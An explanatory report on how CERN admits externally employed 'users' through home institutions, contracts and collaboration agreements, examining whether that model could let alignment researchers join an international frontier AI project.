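# CERN's user model: could alignment researchers join an international frontier AI project without leaving their employers?

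## CERN, its experiments and the people who work there

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is an intergovernmental laboratory for particle physics on the French-Swiss border near Geneva. Most of the physicists who do research there work for other institutions. Freya Blekman, for example, studies particle collisions at CERN as a member of CMS, one of the two largest experiments on the laboratory's main accelerator. *Welcome to CERN* (Litmaath, 2026), an introductory talk from CERN's IT department, lists her affiliation as DESY, Germany's national accelerator laboratory, and the University of Hamburg.

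A CERN "user" is someone who registers with CERN to work on an experiment while another institution employs, enrols or funds them. That institution, called the home institution, is responsible for the person it sends. CERN had 12,639 users at the end of 2025, nearly five for every full-time post on its own budget.

CERN was established by a treaty. Its twelve founding states had finished ratifying it by 1954, according to Litmaath, and Slovenia became the 25th member state in June 2025. According to Cook's *CERN People and the Organization*, a human resources department presentation for newcomers, each member state sends two delegates to a Council, which decides scientific, technical and administrative policy, approves the programme of work and appoints a Director-General. Member states' regular contributions also provided most of CERN's revenue in 2025, 1,227.5 million of 1,438.3 million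 Swiss francs, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026).

### The host laboratory and the collaborations

In return, the states mainly get a set of machines. The largest is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring in which two beams of protons, or sometimes heavier nuclei, travel in opposite directions and collide at four points. A chain of smaller accelerators feeds it and also supplies beams to dozens of smaller experiments. As the host laboratory, CERN builds and runs the accelerators, the site, the power supply, the safety service and a good deal of computing.

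The detectors around the collision points, however, each belong to a collaboration, a group of universities and laboratories that jointly design, pay for, build and run the detector and analyse its data. ATLAS and CMS are the two big general-purpose collaborations at the LHC, while ALICE and LHCb have narrower physics programmes. Some collaborations are smaller, such as the one for the SHiP experiment, which should begin recording data in 2032 and so far involves 42 institutes from 18 countries.

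CERN's annual figures reflect the division of labour between the laboratory and the collaborations. In 2025 the LHC delivered 125.2 inverse femtobarns of proton collisions to ATLAS and 125.7 to CMS (the inverse femtobarn is the unit in which particle physicists count collisions). ATLAS recorded 119 of them and CMS 115. The amount delivered measures how well CERN ran its accelerators, and the gap between delivered and recorded measures how well each collaboration ran its detector. Responsibility for the upgrade now under way is divided similarly, with CERN providing new magnets and radiofrequency cavities in the tunnel and the collaborations providing new tracking detectors, timing layers and readout electronics. The LHC was due to stop on 29 June 2026 so that both could begin the main installation work.

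In 2025, 796 full-time equivalents of CERN's own staff worked on the accelerator programme and about 180 on the four large LHC experiments, including 50.5 on ATLAS and 44.6 on CMS. For comparison, ATLAS had 1,200 doctoral students at the end of that year.

Those staff figures somewhat understate CERN's part in the experiments. Another 55 full-time equivalents went to scientific computing and 167 to scientific support, which includes electronics work for the experiments, and more people worked on detector upgrades under a separate heading. CERN also has physicists in ATLAS and CMS, where it takes part as one institute among many. Outside laboratories contribute to the accelerator as well. American laboratories are supplying 16 of the magnets for the LHC upgrade, and Japanese and Canadian partners are contributing components. The division between CERN and the experiments is therefore not strict,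 but it still matters, because somebody who wants to join CMS has to join through an institution that belongs to CMS. A job at CERN is one way to do that, but far from the usual one.

### Employed and associated

CERN has two classes of personnel. Employed members are either staff, about a third of whom have limited-duration contracts, or fellows and graduates, who come for a few years early in their careers. Associated members have a tie to CERN other than employment, and Cook groups them by the purpose of the association. One group is for international collaboration and includes users, another is for scientists on exchange, such as scientific associates, and a third is for students, trainees and apprentices. A contract of association binds users to CERN's rules without making them its employees.

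The appendices to the same CERN progress report give the latest headcounts:

| Category | Class | At 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Employed | 2,575 (full-time equivalents) |
| Fellows and graduates | Employed | 1,235 |
| Users | Associated | 12,639 |
| Project associates | Associated | 106 |
| Scientific associates | Associated | 38 |
| Doctoral, technical and administrative students | Associated | 441 |
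| Trainees and apprentices | Associated | 75 |

The staff line measures posts on CERN's budget, while the other lines count people. CERN (2023) gave a headcount of 2,658 staff, including those on external funds, and 900 fellows. The number of fellows matches the figure for the end of 2022, which suggests the staff headcount is also from then, when the budget paid for 2,539 full-time equivalents. If the relation between headcount and budgeted posts has held, CERN now has roughly 2,700 staff members, and users outnumber everyone it employs by a little more than three to one.

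The proportions were similar at the end of 2019, when Cook counted 17,662 members of the personnel, of whom 12,427, or about 70 per cent, were users. The number of users then fell by more than a thousand because of the pandemic, reaching a low of 11,233 in 2021, and did not pass its 2019 level again until 2025.

CERN's staff mostly build and run facilities for other people's experiments. According to Cook's breakdown for 2019, only 83 of 2,660 staff members were in category 1, CERN's grade for research physicists. Nearly all the rest were engineers, applied scientists, technicians and administrators. CERN's *Our people* describes the staff's job as designing, building and operating the research infrastructure, and adds that they also help to run the experiments and analyse the data on behalf of the users.

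At the end of 2025, 3,677 PhD students were working on CERN experiments, including the smaller ones outside the LHC. CERN's own doctoral student programme had 258 students. CERN awards no degrees, so all of these students, including those it supports, are enrolled at universities.

All of these figures count people and don't measure the hours they work. A user may live near Geneva for years and look after a piece of detector, or may analyse data at a home university and visit twice a year. The figure of 12,639 is therefore the number of people with a right to take part, not the workforce on site on any given day.

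### Where the users come from

The most recent map of the users covers 31 December 2024. CERN (2025) sorted them by the location of their home institution and by that country's relationship to the organisation:

- Member states: 7,704 users, led by Italy (1,657), Germany (1,260), the United Kingdom (1,029) and France (856).
- Associate member states: 602, of whom 158 were in India, 151 in Türkiye and 141 in Brazil.
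- Observers: 2,330, made up of 2,101 in the United States and 229 in Japan.
- Countries and bodies with cooperation agreements: 1,770, among them 472 in China, 203 in Canada and 184 in South Korea.

About 38 per cent of users came from institutions outside the member states. The United States has more users than any other country, but it is not a member and has no vote in the Council. Its physicists get access to the LHC through the collaborations, to which their universities and national laboratories contribute.

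CERN's users also come from institutions in states that are on poor terms with one another. Those counted under cooperation agreements included 18 users at institutions in Iran, 49 in Taiwan and 305 under the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory at Dubna in Russia. Nigeria, Vietnam and New Zealand had one user each.

The location of a researcher's home institution is a poor guide to their nationality. CERN's *Users by Institute and Nationality 2020* (2021) lists 329 users at institutes in Switzerland, of whom 91 were Swiss. At institutes in the United Kingdom, 528 of 875 users were British, and in Italy 1,287 of 1,388 were Italian. A CERN count of a thousand British users would therefore mean that British institutions vouch for a thousand people, a large minority of whom are probably citizens of other countries. This distinction matters little in particle physics,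 but it would matter more in a field where governments care about researchers' nationality.

### How the arrangement arose

CERN's founders could have created a central institute with a large permanent faculty, and Europe's best particle physicists might have moved there. Some of the founders' colleagues feared this would happen.

There was a strong case for a joint laboratory by the early 1950s, since no single European country was likely to match the accelerators that the United States was building. According to FCT, Portugal's national science agency, the Convention of 1953 gave CERN the task of promoting collaboration between European countries in fundamental research. But those countries already had universities, and a few had accelerators, and the people who ran them did not want to lose budgets and young physicists to Geneva. Niels Bohr in Copenhagen and James Chadwick in Britain were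 at first unenthusiastic about a big new laboratory and would have preferred to build on existing institutes. Such people found it easier to accept a shared machine that physicists could come to use and then return home.

For some years, practice lagged behind that principle. CERN's first accelerator started up in 1957 and the much larger Proton Synchrotron in 1959, so the conflict between resident and visiting physicists took place mainly in the 1960s. The residents began with an advantage because they were on site, knew the machine, and had often built the detectors.

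Bubble chambers helped outside physicists a good deal. A bubble chamber is a tank of liquid in which passing particles leave trails of bubbles. CERN could photograph the trails and send the film to any university that had projectors and people to measure the tracks, so a group could do serious research on CERN collisions while hardly leaving home. Experiments with electronic detectors were harder for visitors, who had to bring equipment to Geneva and compete for beam time, and who complained that resident groups had an advantage. In the early 1960s CERN set up committees to judge proposals for experiments. The European Committee for Future Accelerators, created in 1963, gave physicists outside the laboratory a voice in planning the next machines. Meanwhile, detectors became too big for any one group to build, including CERN's own groups, and collaborations between residents and visitors became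 normal.

It is hard to tell how much of this was a principled defence of the universities and how much was a simple shortage of posts at CERN. Today, CERN could not afford to employ all its users anyway. In 2025 it spent about 105 million Swiss francs on 455 full-time equivalents of staff in its experiments and research programme, or some 230,000 francs each. Employing all 12,639 users at that rate would cost about 2.9 billion francs a year, twice CERN's entire revenue. This estimate is rough, since many users are students and many give CERN only part of their time, but even half that amount would leave no money to run the accelerator. CERN can have a research community of this size only because hundreds of other institutions pay for it.

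### The question for artificial intelligence

Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence see CERN as a template for an international frontier project, in which several states would jointly develop frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. No such project exists, and a handful of companies now develop these models. Alignment research is the work of making such systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and of detecting when they do not. It includes training methods, tests of how a model behaves when it has no sign that it is being tested, and attempts to interpret a model's internal workings. Many of the people who can do this work are employed by universities, non-profit institutes, government bodies or competing companies. The organisers of an international project would want these researchers, and the CERN arrangement is an obvious way to get them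 without asking them all to resign. They would be home-employed researchers, working on the project while another institution continued to pay them.

CERN can admit thousands of people it did not hire, with employers in dozens of countries, because its Convention keeps it out of military work and obliges it to make its results generally available. A frontier AI project would have to guard its model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Unlike the LHC, the weights could be stolen. They would fit on a few ordinary storage drives, and anyone who copied them would have the model. A thief with enough computing power could run it, or strip out its safeguards, the same week. Could alignment researchers join such a project on a CERN user's terms, keeping their employers, and still get close enough to the model to do useful work?

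## What it means to be a CERN user

A physicist needs five documents to become a CERN user. The first three concern the physicist's institution, because CERN deals with the institution before the person. The physicist signs only the last two. An alignment researcher who joined an AI project on the same terms would also need an employer willing to sign first.

### Five documents

A university joins an experiment by signing its Memorandum of Understanding, which lists the member institutions and what each has agreed to contribute. CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding for the Detector Research and Development n (DRDn) Collaboration* (2024), a draft agreement for groups that develop new kinds of detector, requires institutions that join later to get approval from the Collaboration Board, on which every member institution has one seat. The newcomer then signs an addendum with CERN and the collaboration's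 spokesperson. Most of the memorandum is not legally binding. The main exception is the annexed General Conditions, a standard CERN text that binds CERN and every member institution and contains most of the rules about the people those institutions send.

The institution then appoints a team leader, one or two deputies and a safety correspondent, who passes on CERN's warnings about hazards and makes sure the institution issues the necessary certificates. An institution that takes part in two experiments has to set up two teams, according to a guide to these duties from the laboratory's Users' Office (CERN, 2017). The experiment's spokesperson must approve the team leader, whose appointment lapses after at most five years unless the institution renews it.

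Individual researchers can now register. The team leader starts the process online by entering the name of the experiment, the expected length of the association and the share of the researcher's time at CERN. The institution signs a Home Institution Declaration certifying that, throughout the contract, the researcher will have a job, a place as a student, a grant or a retirement pension, along with enough money to live on and health insurance valid in Switzerland and France. It also accepts that CERN will be neither the researcher's employer nor their insurer, and promises to tell CERN if anything changes.

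The researcher certifies much the same things on the registration form, naming the employer, university, grant-giver or pension fund, and CERN may ask for proof. In the version CERN was using in late 2024 (*Registration Form and Contract*, 2024), a one-page contract of association is on the back. It has a line for the average percentage of presence at CERN but none for pay. By signing it, the researcher accepts CERN's Staff Rules and Regulations, including any later amendments. A short-term contract covers a single stay of up to three months and is not renewable. Everyone else gets a long-term contract.

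The form sets no minimum percentage of presence. A physicist who spends eight weeks a year in Geneva would enter about 15 per cent. The form lists Geneva as the duty station for everyone, including people who will spend most of the year elsewhere.

### Who is responsible for what

For years the central rule about users was article 6.2 of the General Conditions. As worded in CERN (2008), it required each institution to ensure that its team members remained its salaried employees for as long as their contract with CERN lasted. Students had to stay enrolled, and sponsored people had to stay under contract to their sponsor. Article 6.1 placed all of them under the authority of CERN's Director-General.

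CERN now lists the 2008 text as a former version. Its replacement dates from December 2020 and was still current in October 2024. Article 5.5 of the newer version requires only a "legal link" between the person and the institution, which may be an employer, a university, a recognised funding body or an equivalent that CERN expressly accepts. The person no longer needs a salary but must have adequate financial resources.

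The older text already covered students and sponsored researchers, so the change is smaller than it looks. It does help retired professors, who had no obvious place in the 2008 wording, although the Users' Office was accepting pensions by 2017. CERN seems to care more about having an institution that takes responsibility for a user than about who pays them.

The division of duties under the 2020 conditions and the Users' Office guide is roughly this:

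| Matter | Home institution | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Pays the user, or confirms another source of support | Pays nothing |
| Health and accident insurance | Provides it, or makes sure that the user buys it | Leaves users outside its own scheme |
| Damage to third parties | Bears whatever CERN's policy excludes | Insures users for their work on the experiment on site |
| Safety | Supplies protective equipment, training, instructions and certificates of fitness | Writes the safety rules, gives courses, measures radiation doses, runs the fire service |
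| Conduct | Sees that its people know the rules and keep them | Makes the rules, and can end the contract |
| Changes | Reports them | Decides whether the association can continue |

Safety is the one matter where the duties of CERN and the university overlap. CERN knows where the radiation and strong magnetic fields are, but the university still has an employer's legal duties, even when the work takes place in a cavern 100 metres under France. Under the 2008 rules, the university had to send a certificate of medical fitness for anyone working in a radiation area and renew it every two years.

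An institution that breaches the General Conditions must pay for CERN's direct losses, but not for indirect ones such as lost income or lost access to installations. For example, if a visiting team ignored the safety rules and damaged a magnet, its university would owe CERN for the magnet but not for the lost beam time. If the parties cannot settle a dispute amicably, it goes to the President of the CERN Council, whose decision is final.

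Under its *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2007, as updated to September 2016), CERN must also protect individual users in respect of acts connected with their functions. It must compensate them for damage they suffer in the course of their work, provided they were not seriously negligent and cannot recover the money from whoever caused it.

The same rules treat users and employees very differently when it comes to authority. CERN's employees work under the Director-General's authority in everything they do for the organisation. Users come under the Director-General's "administrative authority", and only on the site. Employees owe CERN loyalty and may not take instructions from any government or other outside body. Neither rule applies to users, and it is hard to see how the second one could, since a user's employer is an outside body and may well be part of a government. (CERN amended this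 chapter again from January 2023, according to CERN's *Staff rules and regulations*, so the present wording may differ.)

All users must disclose conflicts of interest and refrain from acts that would harm CERN. They need the Director-General's written permission to give their own government information about how CERN functions or to comment on this publicly, but they may talk freely about the science. They may not reveal the details of CERN's contracts with suppliers until three years after they leave. These rules on disclosure are the closest thing to secrecy in the chapter on conduct, and they protect CERN as an institution while leaving its research open. An AI project with model weights to guard would have to write its confidentiality rules more or less from scratch and apply them to people who still took instructions from somebody else.

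CERN's power to discipline users is limited in the same way. CERN can dismiss a user for disciplinary reasons, which ends the contract of association and with it the right to work on the site. It can't take away the user's job, salary or doctoral place, because the home institution controls those and decides whether the misconduct should affect them.

Contracts of association can also end in ordinary ways, such as expiry, resignation or mutual agreement. The CERN Staff Rules in force in 2009 added a ground that applied only to associates, the loss of adequate social cover and of the legal link with the home institution. When a contract ends, the team leader must ensure that the departing user returns the access card, the dosimeter, any radioactive sources and the residence documents issued by Switzerland and France. Cars that users registered tax-free in France also require a formality.

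### Other ways of working at CERN

Several other CERN statuses are easy to confuse with user status. They differ mainly in who pays and why the person comes to CERN.

| Status | Who pays | Basis for being there |
|---|---|---|
| User | A body outside CERN | The home institution's agreement on an experiment |
| Cooperation associate | A body outside CERN | The home institution's agreement on some other joint work |
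| Visiting scientist | An outside employer or a pension | Taking part in the work of a CERN department |
| Scientific associate | An outside employer, with an allowance from CERN | A personal invitation, with the home institution's consent |
| External participant | A body outside CERN | Work on an experiment without being sent to CERN |
| Fellow | CERN | An early-career contract of employment |
| Staff member | CERN | A post in the organisation |

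Cooperation associates are the closest to users and fill in the same form, but they join a CERN department rather than an outside collaboration, and the department head countersigns instead of a team leader. The study for a muon collider, a possible future accelerator, recruits people this way. The International Muon Collider Collaboration's *Addendum No. XX to the Memorandum on Cooperation (MoC)*, a template for participating institutes, allows their experts to come to CERN for between one month and three years.

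A visiting scientist does not need an agreement between CERN and their home institution, which here means the research institution that employs them. Students and grant-holders can't use this status, which requires a job or a pension.

Scientific associates also keep their employer, but CERN chooses them individually and pays them an allowance. CERN pays some project associates an allowance too. A notice from CERN (2020) for a project associate in radiation studies offered a subsistence allowance to cover the extra cost of living near the laboratory. These payments supplement an income from elsewhere and do not make the associate an employee. Sometime between 2018 and 2022, CERN created another category, the experiment associate, for scientists, engineers and technicians with specialised technical or coordination skills, according to CERN's *Administrative Circular No. 11 (Rev. 7)*. The existing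 statuses apparently did not quite fit the people the experiments needed for long periods.

External participants are more relevant to AI, since a researcher can study a model from another continent. They work for a member institution and take part in the experiment, but their institution doesn't send them to CERN. They can still register, and the team leader signs the form as their guarantor on the institution's behalf. CERN can rely on a colleague's signature here because someone who never comes to the site can't be hurt there and has little opportunity to steal anything.

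Fellows and staff do the work the Director-General assigns them. A CERN staff physicist may do the same analysis as a user, but belongs to CERN's own team in the experiment, so CERN is both host laboratory and home institution.

### Hard cases

Suppose a young physicist in CMS moves from one member university to another. Even if their research stays the same, their old university can no longer vouch for them. They have to notify the Users' Office in writing immediately, and the change may end their contract of association. Because the new university is also in CMS, its team leader can register them again, and the interruption only involves paperwork. If they had moved to a bank, or to a university outside the collaboration, nobody there could sign a new registration.

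One way around this may be for a member university to vouch for a researcher whom another body pays. In the Users' Office guide of 2017, the home institution certifies that the researcher has a job with it "or another institution", and the registration form has separate spaces for the home institution and the employer. The 2020 conditions still require a legal link with the member institution, so the university would presumably have to give the researcher an honorary post or something similar.

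Students qualify through enrolment, with their university as the home institution. A doctoral student does not need a job but must have some source of money to live on. The link to the university ends at graduation, even if the student's part of the detector is unfinished. To remain a user, they then need a job at a member institution or some other recognised link. Students on CERN's own doctoral programme are not users and come by individual invitation, with their university's consent.

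Employees of private companies have a harder time becoming users. Under the draft memorandum for detector development, a company takes part through a written agreement with a member institution. The Collaboration Board must approve the agreement, and the company gets no seat on either of the collaboration's boards. A user's home institution must have its own agreement with CERN, so an engineer at such a company would seem unable to register as a user through the company. This is workable in particle physics because nearly all of its researchers are in universities and public laboratories, but alignment researchers at AI companies would need a different rule.

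Nationality does not determine whether someone can be a user, although the registration form records it and some users need a visa. In CERN's count for 2020, 73 per cent of users were nationals of the country where their institution was. Among countries with many users, Switzerland was near the low end, at little more than a quarter, and Italy was near the high end, at over nine tenths. Only half of the 1,839 users at American institutions were American. Of the 1,021 users at Russian institutions, 937 were Russian, so a rule against those institutions would have affected 84 people of other nationalities, but no Russians at institutions elsewhere.

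### The end of cooperation with Russia

CERN adopted such a rule after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. On 8 March, the Council suspended Russia's observer status. In June it decided to end cooperation altogether, according to *Concerning CERN* (2024), an article in the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. People from Russian institutions who held CERN passes in the spring and summer of 2022 could keep working until 30 November 2024, but CERN would issue no new passes to people from institutions in Russia or Belarus.

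The date was set by CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia, which was signed in April 2019 and took effect on 1 December 2019. Such agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives written notice at least six months before the end. In December 2023 the Council formally decided to let the Russian and Belarusian agreements expire. CERN announced that the agreement with Belarus would end on 27 June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November 2024.

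Letting the main agreement lapse would not have ended all cooperation, because Russian institutes had also signed memoranda for individual experiments. The Council terminated those from the same date. Under its resolution, part of which appears in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, the measures apply to CERN's relations with institutes and do not affect scientists of Russian nationality who belong to institutes elsewhere.

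A user's home institution must have an agreement with CERN, and after 30 November the Russian institutes had none, so CERN did not need to dismiss anyone for who they were or what they had done. CERN's October 2024 draft memorandum for detector development has an express clause for such cases, which would let CERN end an institution's participation once the Council has restricted collaboration with that institution or with institutions from a particular state. It would also let a collaboration expel a member by a two-thirds vote of its board.

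It is less certain how many people lost their status. CERN had 1,033 users at Russian institutes at the end of 2017 and nearly as many in 2020. By September 2024, the decision was expected to affect some 500 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted* (2024). When it took effect, Euromaidan Press' *CERN severs Russian science ties, three years after Ukraine invasion* (2024) put the number at nearly 350, citing the Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo. The later figure is probably closer to the number still working with CERN at the end, since contracts would have run out and people would have found other jobs during the autumn.

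CERN lost fewer users than the difference between a thousand and 350 suggests. The 2020 count has no separate entry for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow, so it very likely includes JINR's users under Russia. JINR had 305 users at the end of 2024, and the decision did not apply to it. If the number was similar in 2020, Russia's national institutes had about 700 users then. Some of those who left before November 2024 would have left anyway, as students graduated and physicists retired, and after June 2022 nobody could replace them.

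A CERN press officer told Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) that about 90 people had stayed by finding affiliations in Europe or the United States, and that a much smaller number were still looking for jobs outside Russia. The article adds that CERN gave priority to scientists who were essential to running the accelerator or the experiments. Between 15 and 20 per cent of those at risk kept their place, depending on whether the 500 includes the 90.

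For those 90, the rule worked as the Council intended. They had a new employer but the same nationality and expertise, and presumably often the same task on the same detector. For the others, access to CERN depended on whether a foreign laboratory would hire them and whether they were able and willing to leave Russia. CERN treats people who went back to Russian institutes like anyone else who leaves a collaboration.

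CERN wanted this rule to end its relations with institutions of the Russian state, not to keep secrets from Russian physicists. It gave up money to do so, since Russia had been paying about 4.5 per cent of the experiments' annual operating costs. The rule would be of little use to a government worried about individual Russians having access to a machine, because a new employment contract was enough to satisfy it. National-security vetting examines the person.

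The exception for JINR in Dubna followed from the same concern with institutions. JINR is an association of mostly former Eastern Bloc states and has worked with CERN since 1957. In September 2024, CERN spokesman Arnaud Marsollier told The Moscow Times that JINR's employees could carry on because it counts as an international organisation. heise online's *CERN* reports that the Council had decided that June not to terminate its agreement with JINR. But CERN and JINR had already given up their observer status with each other, stopped starting new collaborations and ended joint conferences, and scientists from each side could no longer sit on the other's committees.

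Ukrainian researchers objected that the Russian state provides more than 80 per cent of JINR's money. They had a point, since it was odd to exempt JINR if the purpose was to stop working with institutions that the Russian state funds. CERN based its decision on JINR's legal form, which also meant that a physicist in Russia could keep access to the LHC by taking a job at JINR.

The Insider, another independent Russian outlet, has since reported that CERN will close this route to newcomers but leave existing contracts in place, so physicists who already work on joint projects through JINR could continue.

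## What institutions owe an experiment and what they get in return

A university that joins an experiment gets access to the data and a place for its physicists on the author list. In return, it contributes detector parts, money, labour and computing. Most of a Memorandum of Understanding is not legally binding, so a collaboration depends heavily on its members wanting to keep these benefits.

### Parts, labour, money and computing

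Under CERN's General Conditions of 2008, universities keep ownership of the detector parts they bring to CERN, but must keep them available until the experiment is over. CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding for Maintenance and Operation* (2014), the agreement on running costs for one LHC experiment (apparently LHCb), calls it a "fundamental principle" that an institute which contributes equipment also helps provide the people who operate and repair it. A group that builds part of a tracking detector may still be looking after it twenty years later.

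The exchange is simplest in a small experiment such as NA61/SHINE, which fires beams from one of CERN's older accelerators at fixed targets. It had 24 member institutions at the time of CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding for Collaboration in the NA61/SHINE experiment* (2008). Each institution, whatever its size, owed 7,000 Swiss francs that year to a common fund and had to send people for shifts in proportion to its membership. New readout electronics for the main tracking chambers would cost 440,000 francs. The Budapest group would pay half, Karlsruhe and a set of Swiss groups would pay 100,000 each, and the common fund would cover the rest. CERN paid for the electricity and ran the two superconducting magnets.

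The running-cost memorandum for an LHC experiment sorts expenses into categories. Category A covers shared costs, and each funding agency pays in proportion to the number of its scientists who hold a doctorate and have the right to sign the collaboration's papers. A flat fee would be unfair because one institution may send two physicists and another sixty. The collaboration counts these scientists every year on 30 September. Doctoral students may also sign papers, but they do not add to the bill. Category B covers the upkeep of particular parts of the detector, and the institutes responsible for those parts pay for it. CERN pays for category C, the general services it provides as host laboratory.

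CMS has long divided its shared costs by headcount as well. *Preliminary Draft Budget for M&O 2009* (Petrilli, 2008) calculated the provisional shares from the collaboration's latest list of PhDs.

Institutes normally pay category A in cash, and even those allowed to pay partly in kind owe a fixed minimum. But sometimes a collaboration would rather have a person than the money. When CMS needed another engineer to survey the positions of detector parts, at a cost of 90,000 francs, the CMS Collaboration (2011) said it would much rather have an institute or funding agency contribute one directly than hire someone.

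Separate agreements cover computing. Member countries run computing centres in a shared network, the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, which handled about 1.5 million jobs a day in 2025, according to CERN. Outside reviewers check how well the experiments use it. In spring 2026 they asked all four large experiments to monitor processor time lost to failed jobs and to manage unused data on disk better, according to *第62回 LHC RRB 報告* (2026), notes that delegates from KEK, Japan's national accelerator laboratory, took at a meeting with the funding agencies.

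### Who makes the decisions

An institution's commitments start with a Memorandum of Understanding, which CERN signs with the institution or with the agency that funds it. The memorandum lists the members and their contributions, the funding agencies, and the people with particular responsibilities. It also sets a budget and a timetable for construction.

Within those terms, a collaboration can organise itself as it likes. In ATLAS and CMS, the institutions sit on a Collaboration Board, which elects a spokesperson to lead the experiment for a fixed term. ATLAS had 6,014 active members at 176 institutions in April 2026. Its present spokesperson, Stéphane Willocq, is a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and, like most of the people he leads, is employed by his home institution rather than by CERN.

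Many of the people who run parts of an experiment are also paid by their home institutions while they direct colleagues who work for other employers. Slides from CIEMAT, a public research centre in Madrid, list the posts that physicists at three Spanish institutions have recently held in the CMS experiment. One coordinated the upgrade of the trigger, the system that decides which collisions to record, and another chaired the statistics committee.

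The funding agencies meet separately, in the Resources Review Board. Each agency has one representative, the managements of CERN and the collaboration attend, and CERN's director of research chairs the meetings. The board approves the experiment's budgets, how costs are shared, and any change that would require a new memorandum. It normally meets twice a year. The collaboration presents its estimates in spring, a Scrutiny Group appointed by the board reviews them over the summer, and the board votes on the next year's budget in autumn. If the agencies cannot agree on running costs, the last agreed arrangement stays in force, so a funding dispute alone does not shut down a detector.

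At the autumn 2025 meeting, according to KEK's *第61回 LHC RRB 報告* (2025), the Scrutiny Group found nothing wrong with the four experiments' accounts for 2024 or their requests for 2026, and the board approved the ATLAS running costs. The board also approved a new instrument for measuring collision rates, to which Italy and Norway will contribute.

By spring 2026, ATLAS had recalculated the price of the upgrade parts it buys through CERN, and expected about 14 million francs of increases and 18.4 million of savings. KEK puts the uncertainty at about 30 per cent. This gave the agencies a harder problem, because savings elsewhere do little to help an agency whose own part of the detector has become more expensive. The management had to show each agency its share of the increase.

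The reviewers of these budgets come from the community they review. José M. Hernández, who chairs the group that scrutinises computing requests, chaired the CMS board for computing resources until 2025, according to CIEMAT. That experience should help him find waste, but an AI project that wanted independent control of its spending might consider such reviewers too close to the people they review.

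### The yearly bill for four authors

The CIEMAT slides give the number of Spanish physicists in CMS and the Spanish bill, which is enough to estimate what a small group pays. CMS has 2,251 members who sign its papers. Of these, 1,401 have a doctorate and count towards the bill, including 44 in Spain. The running costs below appear to be for 2027, and the calculation assumes that they cover all the Spanish groups.

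| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| CIEMAT, categories A and B | €332,840 |
| Institute of Physics of Cantabria and University of Oviedo, categories A and B | €288,770 |
| Total for Spain | €621,610 |
| Paying authors in Spain | 44 |
| Average per paying author | about €14,100 |
| Group with four paying authors | about €56,500 |

At the slides' exchange rate, €56,500 is about 52,800 Swiss francs. If CMS collected as much per author everywhere as it does in Spain, it would receive about 18.5 million francs a year, a rough estimate of its whole budget for categories A and B.

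The average covers all the categories, but only category A rises with the number of authors. Hiring a fifth physicist would therefore add less than €14,100 to the bill for the group of four. The group would pay more than €56,500 if it looked after a large piece of the detector.

Institutions pay extra for upgrades. Spain's share of the common fund for the CMS upgrade was 482,000 francs. An increase of nearly 212,000 is due by the end of 2026, and Spain is also expected to contribute 301,000 to a separate detector upgrade fund. Together these come to roughly 90,000 francs for every four paying authors, spread over several years. CIEMAT has already covered 186,000 of the 301,000 by helping to build a new calorimeter, which measures the energy of particles.

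None of this includes salaries, which would come to several times the fee. A university that sends four physicists to CMS therefore contributes much more in staff time than in cash.

Even so, the cash can be hard to find. CMS needs regular payments in Swiss francs, while national research grants arrive in euros on a different schedule. The next Spanish particle physics grant starts on 1 September 2027, and transfers to CERN have to go through the Council of Ministers, so the Spanish groups could not use that grant to pay the 2027 fee in time. Instead, they asked for the money two years early, in an application for a computing grant.

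### Service work and the author list

Collaborations tie authorship to the work of running the experiment, so paying the fee is not enough to make someone an author. People have to staff the control room at night, calibrate instruments, write software and answer the phone when a cooling system fails. Very little of this work produces a paper that a physicist could call their own, so collaborations use authorship to make sure that somebody does it.

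In ATLAS, a newcomer first joins through a member institution and agrees on a technical task with a supervisor. The task, such as improving the alignment of a detector or testing modules for the upgrade, must take at least 80 working days. The qualifying period lasts at least a year, during which the newcomer must spend at least half of their research time on ATLAS. Once the collaboration has accepted the work, the newcomer's name goes on the author list and appears on every physics paper, including papers about measurements they did not work on.

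CMS has similar rules. A newcomer must work on the experiment for about a year and do roughly six months of "experimental physics responsibilities", which include shifts, detector maintenance and computing. After that, the institute owes several months of such work each year for each of its authors. Members of the group can divide the work among themselves, and often a student takes the shifts while a senior physicist runs a detector project. An institute with four authors might owe about a person-year of work annually, on top of the €56,500.

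ATLAS's author list had about 2,600 people in April 2026, or 43 per cent of its active members. The other members include engineers, technicians, master's students and newcomers who are still qualifying. NA61/SHINE normally keeps authors on its list for a year after they leave, and longer if a paper depends on a special contribution they made. This is sensible because a detector may produce its best result a decade after it is built.

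Alignment researchers would probably find the qualifying year the strangest part of the arrangement. A specialist in interpreting neural networks could spend months maintaining test software before getting any credit for research. But an AI project would also have to stop visitors from using a shared system while leaving its upkeep to the host's employees, and the rule does this.

### What makes members keep their promises

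Suppose a university has promised to supply electronics, and its engineer falls a year behind. Neither the spokesperson nor CERN can dismiss the engineer. Under the running-cost memorandum, the collaboration tries to resolve the default first, and the Resources Review Board deals with it if that fails. The memorandum mentions "specific action against the defaulter" but doesn't define it. If the money never arrives, the board has to work out how to make up the loss.

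A funding agency can also leave, but it has to give eighteen months' notice and negotiate "reasonable compensation". A court is unlikely to enforce payment.

The collaboration's main leverage over institutes is the author list. If an institute neglects its service work, the collaboration can refuse to add its new students or remove the names already listed, and a group without authors can hardly justify its next grant. For a young physicist, being left off the list is a much more serious threat than anything in CERN's disciplinary rules.

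Funding agencies have their own reasons to pay. At every meeting of the Resources Review Board, an official reports which countries have paid and which have not, in front of all the others. CIEMAT also argues in its slides to the Spanish government that Spain's CERN subscription pays for the accelerator but does not get Spanish physicists into the discoveries. Unless Spain also funds the experiments, it will have helped pay for an accelerator that only others use.

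A member state loses its vote in the CERN Council if it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years together. The experiments have no comparable sanction. By the end of 2025, according to CERN, member states had left only 0.1 per cent of that year's contributions unpaid. Associate member states, which pay less and have no vote to lose, had left half of theirs unpaid. The vote may not be the reason for the difference, since some associates have strained budgets.

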